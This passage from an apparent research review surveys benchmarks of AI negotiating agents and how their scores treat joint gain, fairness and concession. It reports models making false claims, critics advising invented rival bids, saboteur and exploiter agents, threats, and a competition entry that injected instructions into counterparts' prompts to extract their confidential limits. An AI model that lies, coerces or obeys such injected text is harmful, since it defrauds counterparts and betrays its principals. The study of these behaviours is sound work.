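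The welfare score multiplies the seven players' points per year and takes the seventh root. If six players earn 4 points a year and the seventh earns nothing, the ordinary average is about 3.4 but the score is zero. A group therefore cannot score well by leaving one member with nothing.

When one model played all seven countries, GPT-4 scored highest. Claude 2 also did better than players who moved at random, but many other models did not. Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one GPT-4 player with an exploiter. It played peacefully until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a program trained to conquer in ordinary Diplomacy, and returned to collecting points towards the end. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. GPT-4 failed to defend against obvious attacks and kept attributing peaceful motives to its attackers. Mukobi and colleagues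 call its messages "extremely dovish and credulous".

The experiment included only five games per setting, because most games used more than three million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and only one run of each exploitation test. It still shows why a welfare score from self-play needs another measure alongside it, since a model that does very well with copies of itself may do badly with other models.

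### Business-school cases in PieArena

Zhu and colleagues built PieArena from cases used in MBA negotiation courses at an American business school. They call the surplus the "pie" and distinguish creating value, which enlarges it, from claiming value, which takes a larger share. Each case gives both sides private payoffs and private outside options, and the parties have up to six rounds to agree.

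Two of the six cases are job offers, in which a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonus, start date, location, assignment and benefits. Two are negotiations over a single price. In another, a buyer insists on full freedom to change how a site is used, but the seller will sell only if the present use continues, so the right result is no deal.

The remaining case is a licence for an invention that needs regulatory approval, with a bonus paid to the inventor only on approval. If the firm puts the chance of approval at 20% and the inventor puts it at 60%, a bonus of 100 costs the firm 20 by its own estimate and is worth 60 to the inventor, so the joint payoff appears to rise by 40. But any bonus paid is just a transfer from the firm to the inventor, and at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Unless the bonus gives the inventor a reason to help win approval, the joint gain exists only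 in the parties' opinions, and one of them will regret the deal.

Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models. Only 232 responded reliably, and 149 of those walked away from the impossible case in all six attempts. After further checks and the addition of newer models, 13 remained. The researchers ran more than 25,000 negotiations between models and collected 167 sessions with students.

#### Creating value with a copy

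In mirror-play, a model negotiates one of the job cases with a copy of itself 20 times. Because both sides have the same ability, their combined total measures how well the model finds trades. For comparison, 23 pairs of students reached an average of 87.4% of the maximum total.

Zhu and colleagues tested each model with and without a harness, extra software that structures a model's work. They based the harness on research on shared intentionality, the human ability to form joint goals, which psychologists regard as a foundation of cooperation. Before each message, the harness has the model write two private texts. The first tracks the offers so far and estimates what the other side wants most, and the second plans the next move. The harness still serves only one side, because its planning prompt tells the agent to open with strategic anchors and to secure the highest feasible value for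 itself, partly by trading what matters little to it for what matters more.

Without the harness, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students, and six models created significantly less. With the harness, five models did better than the students and none did significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that the harness brings weak models up to a reliable minimum.

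That conclusion needs a qualification, because their averages cover only completed deals with matching, valid terms. PieArena's own definition gives any other negotiation a total of zero. The table applies that rule to five of the models:

| Agent | Valid deals, no harness | Total in those deals | Total with failures as zero | Valid deals, with harness | Total in those deals | Total with failures as zero |
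|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 of 20 | 96% | 91% | 19 of 20 | 97% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 of 20 | 95% | 95% | 18 of 20 | 95% | 85% |
| Grok 3 | 19 of 20 | 85% | 81% | 15 of 20 | 96% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 20 | 80% | 76% | 20 of 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 of 20 | 75% | 75% | 12 of 20 | 86% | 52% |

Across all 13 models, the harness raised the average total in completed deals from 86% to 92% of the maximum, but cut the number of valid deals from 240 to 222 out of 260. With failures counted as zero, the average is 79% without the harness and 78% with it. This calculation could be too harsh, because some of the failures may be mismatched paperwork and not real breakdowns. Even so, the harness clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5 but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the published averages show a gain for both.

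Differences in how much value the models create seem to come partly from arithmetic. The four that created the most value without the harness calculated their own payoff correctly in more than 93% of multi-issue deals, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because o4-mini was right 96% of the time and still created less value than almost any other model.

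#### Claiming value from a rival

Cross-play sets different models against each other in three cases, and PieArena's rankings come from it. Instead of recording a win or a loss, Zhu and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict what share of the surplus each side gets. Each model has a skill θ. After corrections for who speaks first and which role each side plays, the expected share of model i against model j is

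1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Among models without the harness, GPT-5 is first in the combined ranking with a θ of 0.22, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 is last with −0.36. Under the formula, GPT-5 would get about 64% of the surplus when the two negotiate with each other.

Like any surplus share, this leaves out the size of the surplus, which PieArena measures for every negotiation. In the example with X and Y, an agent that takes 60% of each issue gains 60, which is 60% of the surplus. An agent that trades issues gains 80, which is 50% of a larger surplus. The ranking favours the first agent, although the second gains more for its principal and twice as much for its counterpart.

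In PieArena's results, a model's rank does not always match how much value it creates. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first on multi-issue cases without the harness, yet it created significantly less value than the students when it played itself. GPT-5 created the most value but ranks fourth.

How often this happens is harder to establish. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between total value created and multi-issue ranking is about 0.16 without the harness and about 0.8 with it, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If failed deals count as zero, the correlations are about 0.5 without the harness and 0.3 with it. All four are positive, so these results do not suggest that claiming skill destroys value, and understanding what the other side wants may well help a model both claim and create value. But with 13 models and correlations that vary this much, a high place in the ranking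 is a poor guide to how much value a model creates.

#### Against trained students

Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate against GPT-5. In a price negotiation over a small property, the students were always the sellers. In 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of a fixed surplus of $200,000, and the harness made no significant difference to its share. Some of this advantage may come from being the buyer, since several earlier tests also found that models do better in that role.

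The other test was a job offer with seven issues, and the students were coached on multi-issue bargaining just before it. Across 40 completed deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 with the harness took 46.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This helps show how well GPT-5 bargains against coached students, but the report covers only the split. It does not compare the total surplus with what two students or two copies of GPT-5 would have created in the same case.

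#### Lies and reputation

PieArena also profiles how the models behave. To detect lies, a language model with access to both sides' private instructions counts the false factual claims per message. Another rates each negotiator from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and the average is the negotiator's reputation score. Zhu and colleagues checked both judges against other models and human raters.

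Without the harness, Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 false claims per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Grok 4 about 11. Many models made more false claims when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini was 6 per 100 messages in multi-issue cases and 47 in price-only cases, perhaps because claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer over price, 24 compared with 48 in multi-issue cases.

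GPT-5.2 had the best reputation of the 13 despite its high lie rate, possibly because the reputation judge rates the conversation, where a successful lie looks like any other statement.

In 3,270 multi-issue deals, the side that lied more tended to get a larger share, and the side with the better reputation a smaller one. A difference of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a difference of slightly less than 2 percentage points in share. These associations are modest and do not prove that lying increases a side's share. Zhu and colleagues tested only the effect on share. A joint score could show whether lies also shrink the total, for example by hiding which issue matters more, and their data would allow that test.

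### Whether newer models leave value behind

In mirror-play, the best models of 2025 created almost all the available value, which might suggest that the only remaining problem is how to divide it. In their supply-chain study, Liang and Xu similarly say that capability drives value creation, and their top tier of models realised nearly the whole surplus before subtracting the cost of delay.

AgenticPay reports less encouraging results for newer models. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, with each model playing both sides. At most 8.2% of the negotiations ran out of time, but the completed deals achieved on average only 57% to 67% of the maximum total gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best main score, 42.3 out of 100.

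The division was also uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5% of the maximum total in 21.2% of its deals, more often than any other model, but only 8.5% of its deals were both that close and reasonably balanced. The balance test is lenient, allowing any split up to about 72 to 28 on the frontier. GPT-5.4 came within 5% of the maximum in 14.5% of its deals, and almost the same proportion as Sonnet's, 8.1%, were also balanced. Liu and colleagues conclude that inefficiency and unfairness are separate failures, and their figures support this.

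AgenticPay is harder than a business-school case in several ways. Agents have to read product images, and six of its eight market types involve more than two parties. Scores were lower in those markets, but the average with one buyer and one seller was still only 36.4. The prompts also tell agents to keep their preferences confidential. This protects a principal's price limit, but it means agents can convey which terms matter most only through their offers. Some of the lost value may therefore come from the instructions and not the models. A version of the test that let agents disclose their priorities but not their price limits would show how much.

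Newer models struggle to find joint gains as well as to divide the surplus. The strongest can find nearly all the gains in a clearly specified negotiation with a copy of themselves, but they still miss many in messier settings.

### Agents that give everything away

A joint score rewards an agent for conceding what the other side values more and penalises it for conceding what the other side values less, so a model can't count on raising the total simply by conceding everything. In the example, if B starts from an even split and hands over the rest of X, B's gain falls from 50 to 40 and the joint payoff rises from 100 to 130. If B hands over the rest of Y as well, A has everything and the total falls back to 100, the same as under the even split.

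The objection is much stronger when money is involved. B could agree to the efficient trade and then pay A its entire gain of 80, leaving A with 160 and B with nothing. A principal would have no reason to use an agent that negotiated like B, but a joint score cannot detect the problem, because the payment cancels out of the total and the joint payoff is still the maximum. Almost every commercial negotiation includes a price.

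The product of the two sides' gains falls to zero when either side gets nothing. For the same total gain, it is also lower when one agent gains much more than its counterpart, so using it as a score assumes a view about how the parties should choose among efficient deals.

Self-play can't show whether a model concedes too much. If a model plays both roles equally often, its average payoff is half the joint payoff, however the two copies divide the surplus. A model that concedes everything to its copy can therefore score as well as one that bargains evenly. Only other opponents can expose the difference, which is why Mukobi and colleagues added exploiters and Davidson and colleagues ran cross-play. Liu and colleagues ran a small test of a related weakness. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century.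 Both models they tested as sellers, GPT-5.4 and an open model from Alibaba, consistently refused.

A benchmark can answer the objection by publishing each side's gain from cross-play, with failed deals counted as zero. An agent that gives everything away would have a low gain of its own, one that takes everything would leave its counterparts with little, and one that misses trades would lower the combined gain. PieArena already records these gains for every negotiation between different models, but its leaderboard reduces them to a share.

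## Deception, pressure and warmth in negotiation

Each side's gain shows how a negotiation ended, but not which tactics the agents used. If a seller's agent gets 54 instead of 50 in the 40/60 sale, it may have made a good argument or invented a rival bid, and a program that scores only the price will treat both the same. The tactic matters for joint welfare because some tactics enlarge the surplus, while others shift it from one side to the other or destroy it.

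### Four ways to gain more

An agent can reveal what it wants, argue, mislead or threaten. The table compares examples of each with an uneventful sale at 50.

| Tactic | Case | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | They agree on 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reveal | The buyer says same-day delivery is worth an extra 6, it costs the seller 2, and they agree on 54 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
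| Argue | The seller shows that similar items recently sold for 54, and the buyer pays that | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Mislead | The seller invents a rival bid, and the buyer pays 54 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Mislead | The seller hides a fault that makes the item worth only 35 to the buyer, who pays 50 | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Threaten | The buyer demands a price of 35, threatening false reviews that would cost the seller 10, and the seller gives in | −5 | 25 | 20 |
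| Threaten | The seller refuses, and the buyer posts the reviews at a cost of 2 | −10 | −2 | −12 |

Revealing a preference raises the two sides' total gain when they value something differently, as with the delivery. Revealing a price limit usually just helps the other side claim more, although it can save a deal. A seller holding out for 50 may settle for 45 after learning that the buyer cannot pay more.

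Arguments about price mostly shift money between buyer and seller, but a true fact can also make a deal possible. If the seller won't accept less than 40 and the buyer wrongly thinks the item is worth 35, they can't agree on a price. A service record showing that it is worth 60 lets them trade, for a joint surplus of 20.

A lie can increase the total value of a deal only by accident, for example when it persuades an overcautious buyer to make a purchase that turns out well. More often it shifts money from one side to the other, and it can destroy value by preventing a deal. If a seller invents a rival bid of 61, for example, a buyer whose limit is 60 will walk away. Models lie in these tests, as PieArena's counts of false claims showed, and *LLM Rationalis?* reports occasional deceptive tactics in four leading models of 2025.

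A successful threat transfers money from one side to the other, and a failed one can leave both worse off. The exception is a penalty that both parties accept in advance, as in a contract. Dafoe and colleagues accordingly don't treat all coercive ability as harmful, and give as useful examples parents who physically stop a child from running into the road and states that hold a monopoly on violence.

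### Why an honest refusal is not coercion

The 2020 agenda defines coercion by its use of threats or force but doesn't define a threat. A buyer who says "45 or I walk away" is making a threat in the everyday sense, but if that counted as coercion, almost every negotiation would be coercive, because either side can decline to trade.

A better test is whether refusing leaves the other party worse off than if the two had never met. If the buyer will honestly pay no more than 45 and the seller refuses, the seller still has an item worth 40, so the buyer has only withheld a benefit. Under the threat of false reviews, refusing leaves the seller 10 worse off, which is why the seller might accept 35. Honest refusals can move the price anywhere between 40 and 60, but only a threat, a lie or a mistake can move it outside that range.

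An honest refusal can still lose a worthwhile deal. A buyer who claims a limit of 45 but would pay 55 is misleading the seller, which is a different fault from coercion.

The test is harder to apply when the parties already do business. Suppose a supermarket buys most of a small farm's crop, and its agent demands a 10% price cut or it will buy elsewhere. Refusing leaves the farm much worse off than it is today, but no worse off than if the supermarket had never been a customer. Whether the demand is coercive depends on which of these situations is the baseline, and the 2020 agenda doesn't specify which. Such cases are probably common, since Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, already use negotiating agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

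### Greedy agents and saboteurs

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to a group when one member stops compromising. They adapted a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a building project. In their main version, the company Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Scotland. It must settle the government grant, the location, the environmental impact, compensation for neighbouring cities and the hiring rules. The other parties are the ministry that pays the grant, the city's governor, a trade union, an environmental group and the neighbouring cities.

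Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has private scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a minimum acceptable score. Eventix, for example, gets up to 35 points for the grant and needs 55 in total. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto. Only 55 of the 720 deals pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties.

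The agents take 24 turns in random order, writing private notes before each public message. Eventix then names a final deal, and a program checks whether it meets the minimums.

In the basic game, the prompts tell every agent that any deal above its minimum is better than none. A greedy agent's prompt tells it to get the highest score it can while still aiming for a deal. A saboteur scores more if there is no deal, and its prompt suggests isolating one party by pushing for terms that party would oppose and others might support. All the results below come from GPT-4, which newer models replaced long ago.

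| Agents that do not compromise | Games in which the final deal passed |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| A saboteur that picks its own target | 63% |
| A saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Eventix itself, playing greedily | 27% |

All five variants did worse than the basic game, but with about 20 games per variant, only the fall to 27% is clearly too large to be chance. The saboteur games also required all five of the other parties to reach their minimum, whereas the basic game allowed any one of the four parties without a veto to miss theirs. Some of the fall may come from this stricter rule rather than from sabotage.

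In the published transcript of a greedy environmental group, the agent makes no threats and tells no lies. It says it is flexible on jobs, the grant and compensation, and offers to support the others on those issues if they back stronger environmental measures. Trades like this can raise a joint score. The damage came from how the others responded. In one game, Eventix gave way on the environment and proposed a deal worth 49 points to itself, below its minimum of 55, hoping for a 10-point bonus for unanimous agreement.

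The saboteurs were less effective than one might fear. Other agents sometimes noted in private that one party's proposals were out of line, and they often followed the majority. Attacks on an assigned target worked better and lowered the target's score in the final deal, especially when the saboteur wanted the same things as the two parties with a veto. GPT-3.5 could not play the saboteur convincingly, so sabotage in this game took a more capable model.

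A deal could also hurt a party without any greed or sabotage. In the basic game, agents reached a passing deal 81% of the time but satisfied all six parties only 33% of the time. So in nearly half of the games, five parties agreed on terms that left the sixth below its minimum.

In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) reran the game with newer, mostly open models, playing ten games with each. GPT-4o Mini matched GPT-4 at 80%, although it never satisfied all six parties. Llama 3.3 70B reached 70%. Most models with fewer than ten billion parameters struggled to follow the format.

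In another test, Eventix worked alone, proposing deals to itself without any messages from the other parties. In many versions of the game, it did about as well as the full group. The shared instructions describe each party and issue, so a model can guess what an environmental group or a tourism department wants. The other parties also have little power, because only Eventix names the final deal and the program casts their votes.

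A high success rate in this game is therefore weak evidence of negotiating skill. The greedy and saboteur results may be more informative, since they suggest that conversation can keep a leader from reaching a deal it might have found alone.

García and colleagues also added a measure of how unequal the parties' gains are, the Gini coefficient. For n parties with gains x₁ to xₙ and average gain x̄, it is

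Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In a two-party sale, the measure is 0 at an even split and 0.5 when one side takes everything. At a price of 41 in the 40/60 sale, it is 0.45. GPT-4o Mini's compromising groups averaged between 0.11 and 0.15, depending on the prompt. The measure can show that one party did badly, but not whether the deal left that party below its minimum, and so worse off than with no deal.

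### What warmth and dominance did in the MIT competition

Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote the greedy and saboteur prompts themselves. In a competition run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University in February 2025, 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote the prompts. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) analysed all 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so differences between agents came from the entrants' instructions.

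A preliminary round had 254 agents haggle over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a chair's price, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each pair met twice in each exercise, swapping roles.

#### How the organisers scored the agents

Entrants knew that the organisers would judge them on four measures. The first was value claimed, the agent's own gain. For the chair, this was the difference between the agreed price and the agent's outside option, the stated price at which a furniture shop would buy or sell the same item. A failed deal scored zero. For the contracts, it was the agent's points, up to 3,500, or 500 if the talks failed. The second measure was value created, the sum of both sides' points, which applied only to the contracts. The other two were the number of messages and a questionnaire that each agent filled in about its counterpart.

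To study style, Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and the ratings largely matched GPT-4.5's.

They then estimated how outcomes changed with each rating while holding the other constant. The table converts their estimates into the effect of making a prompt 50 points warmer or 50 points more dominant. "None" means no statistically clear effect.

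| Outcome | Warmer, all negotiations | Warmer, completed deals | More dominant, all negotiations | More dominant, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair: own gain | +3 | none | +3 | +4 |
| Employment: own points | +112 | −33 | none | +28 |
| Rental: own points | +226 | −90 | none | none |
| Employment: both sides' points | +338 | none | none | −7 |
| Rental: both sides' points | +522 | none | none | −17 |

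For scale, the average agent gained about 28 on the chair, 1,634 points on the employment contract and 1,900 on the rental contract.

#### Why warm agents did better

Warm agents earned more because they closed more deals, even though they got slightly worse terms in the contracts they signed. The two sides together got 1,000 points when a contract negotiation failed, about 4,300 when they agreed on an employment contract, and about 5,500 when they agreed on a rental contract. The gains of 338 and 522 points therefore correspond to roughly 10 to 12 more deals per 100 negotiations.

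Within each type, completed deals had nearly the same total value, so better trades could have added little. Nearly all the lost value came from the 31% of employment negotiations and 37% of rental negotiations that failed. Subtracting the warm agent's own gain from the total also suggests that its counterparts gained more than it did.

Dominance mostly moved value from one side to the other. In completed deals, dominant agents got somewhat more in the chair and job negotiations, while the total value of the contracts fell by less than 1%. Dominant agents did no better overall in the contract negotiations.

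Vaccaro and colleagues attribute this partly to dominant agents' "propensity to create impasses". Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT's business school, likewise reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. However, the published regressions show no clear effect of dominance on whether agents reached a deal in any of the four exercises. Dominant agents did talk for longer, and longer conversations failed more often, but the trait clearly associated with failed deals was a lack of warmth. Agents could apparently be dominant without losing deals if they were also warm.

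Warmth and dominance together explain only about 1% or less of the variation in what agents gained from individual negotiations. Entrants chose their own styles, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. GPT-4o-mini may simply respond well to politeness. Each pair also negotiated without memory of earlier meetings. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

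#### Warmth as a tactic

Two entries show that a friendly manner reveals little about an agent's aims. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use "every bit of knowledge you gained from active listening" to extract all the value it could. It did well on both value created and value claimed.

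Warm agents generally asked more questions, and questions were associated with more deals. In the 40/60 sale, a friendly question from the seller about delivery could lead to the trade worth 4 extra, but the buyer's answer could also reveal how badly it needs the item, which would let the seller charge more.

The prompt for the overall winner, NegoMate, told it to work through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before negotiating. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the agent with the most points in the contract negotiations also prepared this way, and hid its reasoning from counterparts. That agent ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and left the second-best impression of any entry. This is a counterexample to the idea that what raises one side's gain never raises the total value, though it is a single agent in one competition.

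Other entrants attacked the counterpart's prompt. Language models tend to follow instructions in the text they read, so an attacker can get an agent to disclose its confidential limits. One such entry was among the best at claiming value. A human negotiator would probably recognise the request as improper, but many of these agents complied. The tactic is deceptive, and it gives the attacker the same advantage as knowing the seller's cost of 40.

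The attacker ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall result because the ranking counted impressions as well as gains. Scoring impressions is a useful check, but it detects only what the counterpart notices, and GPT-5.2's lies in PieArena did not damage its reputation.

Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant after they had seen how their agents compared with others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest competitive pressure as a reason. Yet in the preliminary round, warmth was associated with larger gains, while dominance made no clear difference. This is small-scale evidence that publishing scores changes how people build agents, and that the change can go against the results.

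### Measuring coercion itself

Most negotiation arenas can't measure coercion because the agents can't harm each other, so any threat beyond walking away would be a bluff. The "cunning" GPT-4 in NegotiationArena insulted its opponents but could not harm them. A low rate of threats in such a test is weak evidence of what a model would do if it could delay a payment or publish a damaging review. Welfare Diplomacy comes closer to measuring coercion, since its players can attack one another.

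The 2020 agenda proposes environments for testing agents' disposition to coerce, and it also calls for researchers to decide how AI systems should behave with respect to deception and threats. A test requires that decision, because one that counted every threat as a fault would penalise an agent for reminding a supplier of an agreed penalty clause.

A simple version could add one action to the 40/60 sale: the buyer's agent can spend 2 to make the seller lose 10. Researchers could record whether the agent mentions this option to get a better price, whether it carries out the threat after a refusal, and how much more it earns than without the option. The first two measures would show its disposition, and the third would show its capability. A price below 40 would be a warning sign, but researchers would still have to read the transcript, because weak models also accept losses by mistake.

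The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor for a project running from 2025 to 2026. Hatz aims to develop practical ways to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems and to model the risks at different levels of capability. The foundation cites the dual-use nature of these capabilities as the reason for the project.

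The foundation's list of grants, last updated on 22 July 2025, shows no output from the project, although the foundation warns that recent outputs may be missing. The list also includes a grant relevant to disposition, for Mia Taylor's work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. She is studying how models acquire goals about other agents, such as spite, and whether examples in the training data make this more likely. A spiteful agent would carry out the threat in the 40/60 sale even though it would lose 2, so its threats would be easier to believe.

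## Training agents to win a larger share

A negotiation score affects real agents only if somebody uses it to build them, and researchers have already trained an agent on at least one published score. In 2024, Xia and colleagues released the Amazon prices and the buyer's profit formula from their test. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues split products from the same collection into 802 for training and 128 for testing, and used that formula to reward a buyer's agent. This is good evidence that measuring a skill leads to training it, at least among researchers, but it does not show that the largest AI developers train their main models on public negotiation scores.

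### From a score to an agent

The easiest way to use a benchmark score is to try different instructions for the agent and keep the ones that score well, as many entrants in the MIT competition did. A developer can also add feedback to the conversation, such as a critic's advice, so that the model can adapt without retraining.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good transcripts and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to write similar replies. In reinforcement learning, the model negotiates many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned a high reward.

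Several recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same negotiation. Suppose a buyer's agent tries the 40/60 sale four times. It fails once and closes at 55, 50 and 45, for gains of 0, 5, 10 and 15 and an average of 7.5. Subtracting the average from each gain and dividing by the standard deviation (about 5.6) gives weights of −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training then makes the moves that led to 45 more likely and the moves that led to no deal less likely. The calculation does not include the seller's gains, which were 0, 15, 10 and 5.

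### An AI critic in 2023

An early attempt to make language models better negotiators used only feedback. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two models haggle over the price of a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. A critic, another copy of the model playing one side, then read the conversation and gave that side three suggestions. That player tried again with the advice and the earlier conversation in its prompt, while its opponent, always GPT-3.5, started afresh.

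After one round of advice, Claude 1.3 raised its average selling price from $15.40 to $16.98, Claude Instant from $14.74 to $15.98, and GPT-3.5 from $16.26 to $17.03. Suggestions drawn at random from ten the researchers had written worked about as well. Buying was harder to improve. Claude Instant and GPT-3.5, the two weaker models, cut the price they paid by no more than $0.50, while Claude 1.3 cut it by $1.20 and GPT-4 by $3.00. A model from Cohere did not understand the game, rejecting $10 before accepting $8, and one from AI21 did not follow the advice.

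These models are long obsolete, but the side effects are still relevant. As sellers got better prices over five rounds, they also lost more deals. Fu and colleagues did not set a cost for the seller or a value for the buyer, so we cannot tell from their results whether the higher prices made up for the lost deals. If the balloon had cost the seller $10, Claude 1.3's profit per sale would have risen from $5.40 to $6.98, and losing more than 23% of its sales would have cancelled out the improvement.

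Some of the advice that critics gave to help their players get a better price also amounted to lying. One critic told the seller to mention other interested buyers, although the game had only one buyer. After advice to act surprised at the price, one buyer claimed to have seen a similar balloon elsewhere for $14.

### A score that counts only the buyer

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Aghazada et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark called BargainArena. A closely related benchmark, AgoraBench, followed in February 2026 in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. Both use the same nine settings. One is a plain sale of a single product. The other eight come from four market conditions, each with either one product or four similar ones to choose from. The conditions are a deceptive market, a monopoly, payment by instalments and a seller with a bad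 reputation. In all eight of these settings, either side may misrepresent the goods or its own position.

The score, called MERIT in the later paper, has three parts. Let V be the most the buyer will pay, C the seller's cost, A the seller's first asking price and P the agreed price:

- consumer surplus = (V − P) / (V − C)
- negotiation power = (A − P) / (A − C)
- acquisition ratio = how similar the purchased product is to the one the buyer wanted, from a comparison of numerical representations of the two product names

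MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Consumer surplus is the share of the surplus that goes to the buyer. The maximum score is 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0. The weights in the combined score come from a survey in which 180 online workers compared pairs of negotiations and chose the one that was better for the buyer. The combined score predicted their choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

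Here is how it would score the 40/60 sale if the seller first asked for 70:

| Price | Consumer surplus | Negotiation power | MERIT | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.92 | 1 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 2.60 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.20 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 20 |
| No deal | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A buyer that pays its full limit of 60 makes no profit, but it scores 1.40 on MERIT because it got the product it wanted. MERIT therefore penalises lost deals more heavily than profit does. An agent that gets the price down from 50 to 45 can lose a third of its deals before its average profit falls, but only about 15% before its average MERIT score falls, so an agent trained on MERIT should be less inclined to hold out for a better price than one trained on profit.

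The formula also has flaws. A buyer who paid 65 would lose 5 but still score at least 1.0, more than for walking away, although the prompts forbid such purchases. Negotiation power depends on the seller's opening price as well as the buyer's skill. At a final price of 50, it is 0.67 if the opening price was 70 and 0.83 if it was 100.

Neither benchmark scores the seller, and both papers list their focus on the buyer as a limitation. The papers also report deal rates, which give some indication of the joint gain when there is only one product.

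#### What the feedback changed

The feedback method puts the scoring formula in the buyer's prompt and asks the agent to estimate the seller's cost. In one example, an agent assumed a cost of $300, then raised its estimate to $350 when the seller lowered its price by only $50. Without the formula, agents relied on vaguer tactics, such as pretending to lose interest.

With feedback, GPT-4o's deal rate in BargainArena rose by 19.3 percentage points, which probably increased the joint gain too. The 2026 results differ because most of the newer models already closed nearly every deal. When six newer models bought a single product from a DeepSeek seller, feedback raised their average score from 1.58 to 1.75 but their average deal rate only from 96.4% to 96.6%. The acquisition ratio is constant with only one product, so the extra score must have come from lower prices, at the seller's expense.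 In the 40/60 sale with an asking price of 70, the same improvement would lower the price by about 2.

The 2026 study also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on negotiations that the survey participants had preferred. With four products, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65% to 93%. The average score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57, so nearly all the improvement came from closing more deals. With a single product, fine-tuning changed almost nothing. Training the buyer therefore helped both sides in the four-product setting, probably because the untrained model was failing to close sales that suited both.

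The training transcripts all came from the deceptive market, where the buyer's prompt allowed it to be "deceptive or cunning". An appendix to the paper warns that the benchmark "may inadvertently incentivize or normalize deceptive tactics".

The measured benefit of deception is small. Both papers attribute a 10.6-point rise in buyers' deal rates to deception, but that rise appears only in the deceptive setting that also offers several products. With a single product, the average deal rate was 78.4% in the plain market and 78.6% in the deceptive one. The average score rose from 1.20 to 1.27, which is well within the variation between runs.

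### Deals that o3 should not have got

Bergemann and colleagues studied both what strong negotiators do and what agents learn from training. In a third of the listings in their tournament of 15,000 negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no deal could benefit both. Agents did not know which listings these were.

Sellers usually walked away from the 200 impossible listings, but they gave in more often when the buyer was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On average, sellers facing o3 accepted a price below their own limit in 5% of these cases, compared with 0.4% for the next most effective buyer. GPT-4.1 gave in to o3 on 23 of the listings (11.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 19 (9.5%). When o3 played both sides, the seller never gave in. As a buyer, o3 accepted a loss only 0.1% of the time.

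Each of these sales destroyed value because the item was worth more to the seller than to the buyer. Surplus share does not measure this loss, because a listing with no possible gain has no surplus to share. An agent trained only on surplus share has no reason to avoid such a sale.

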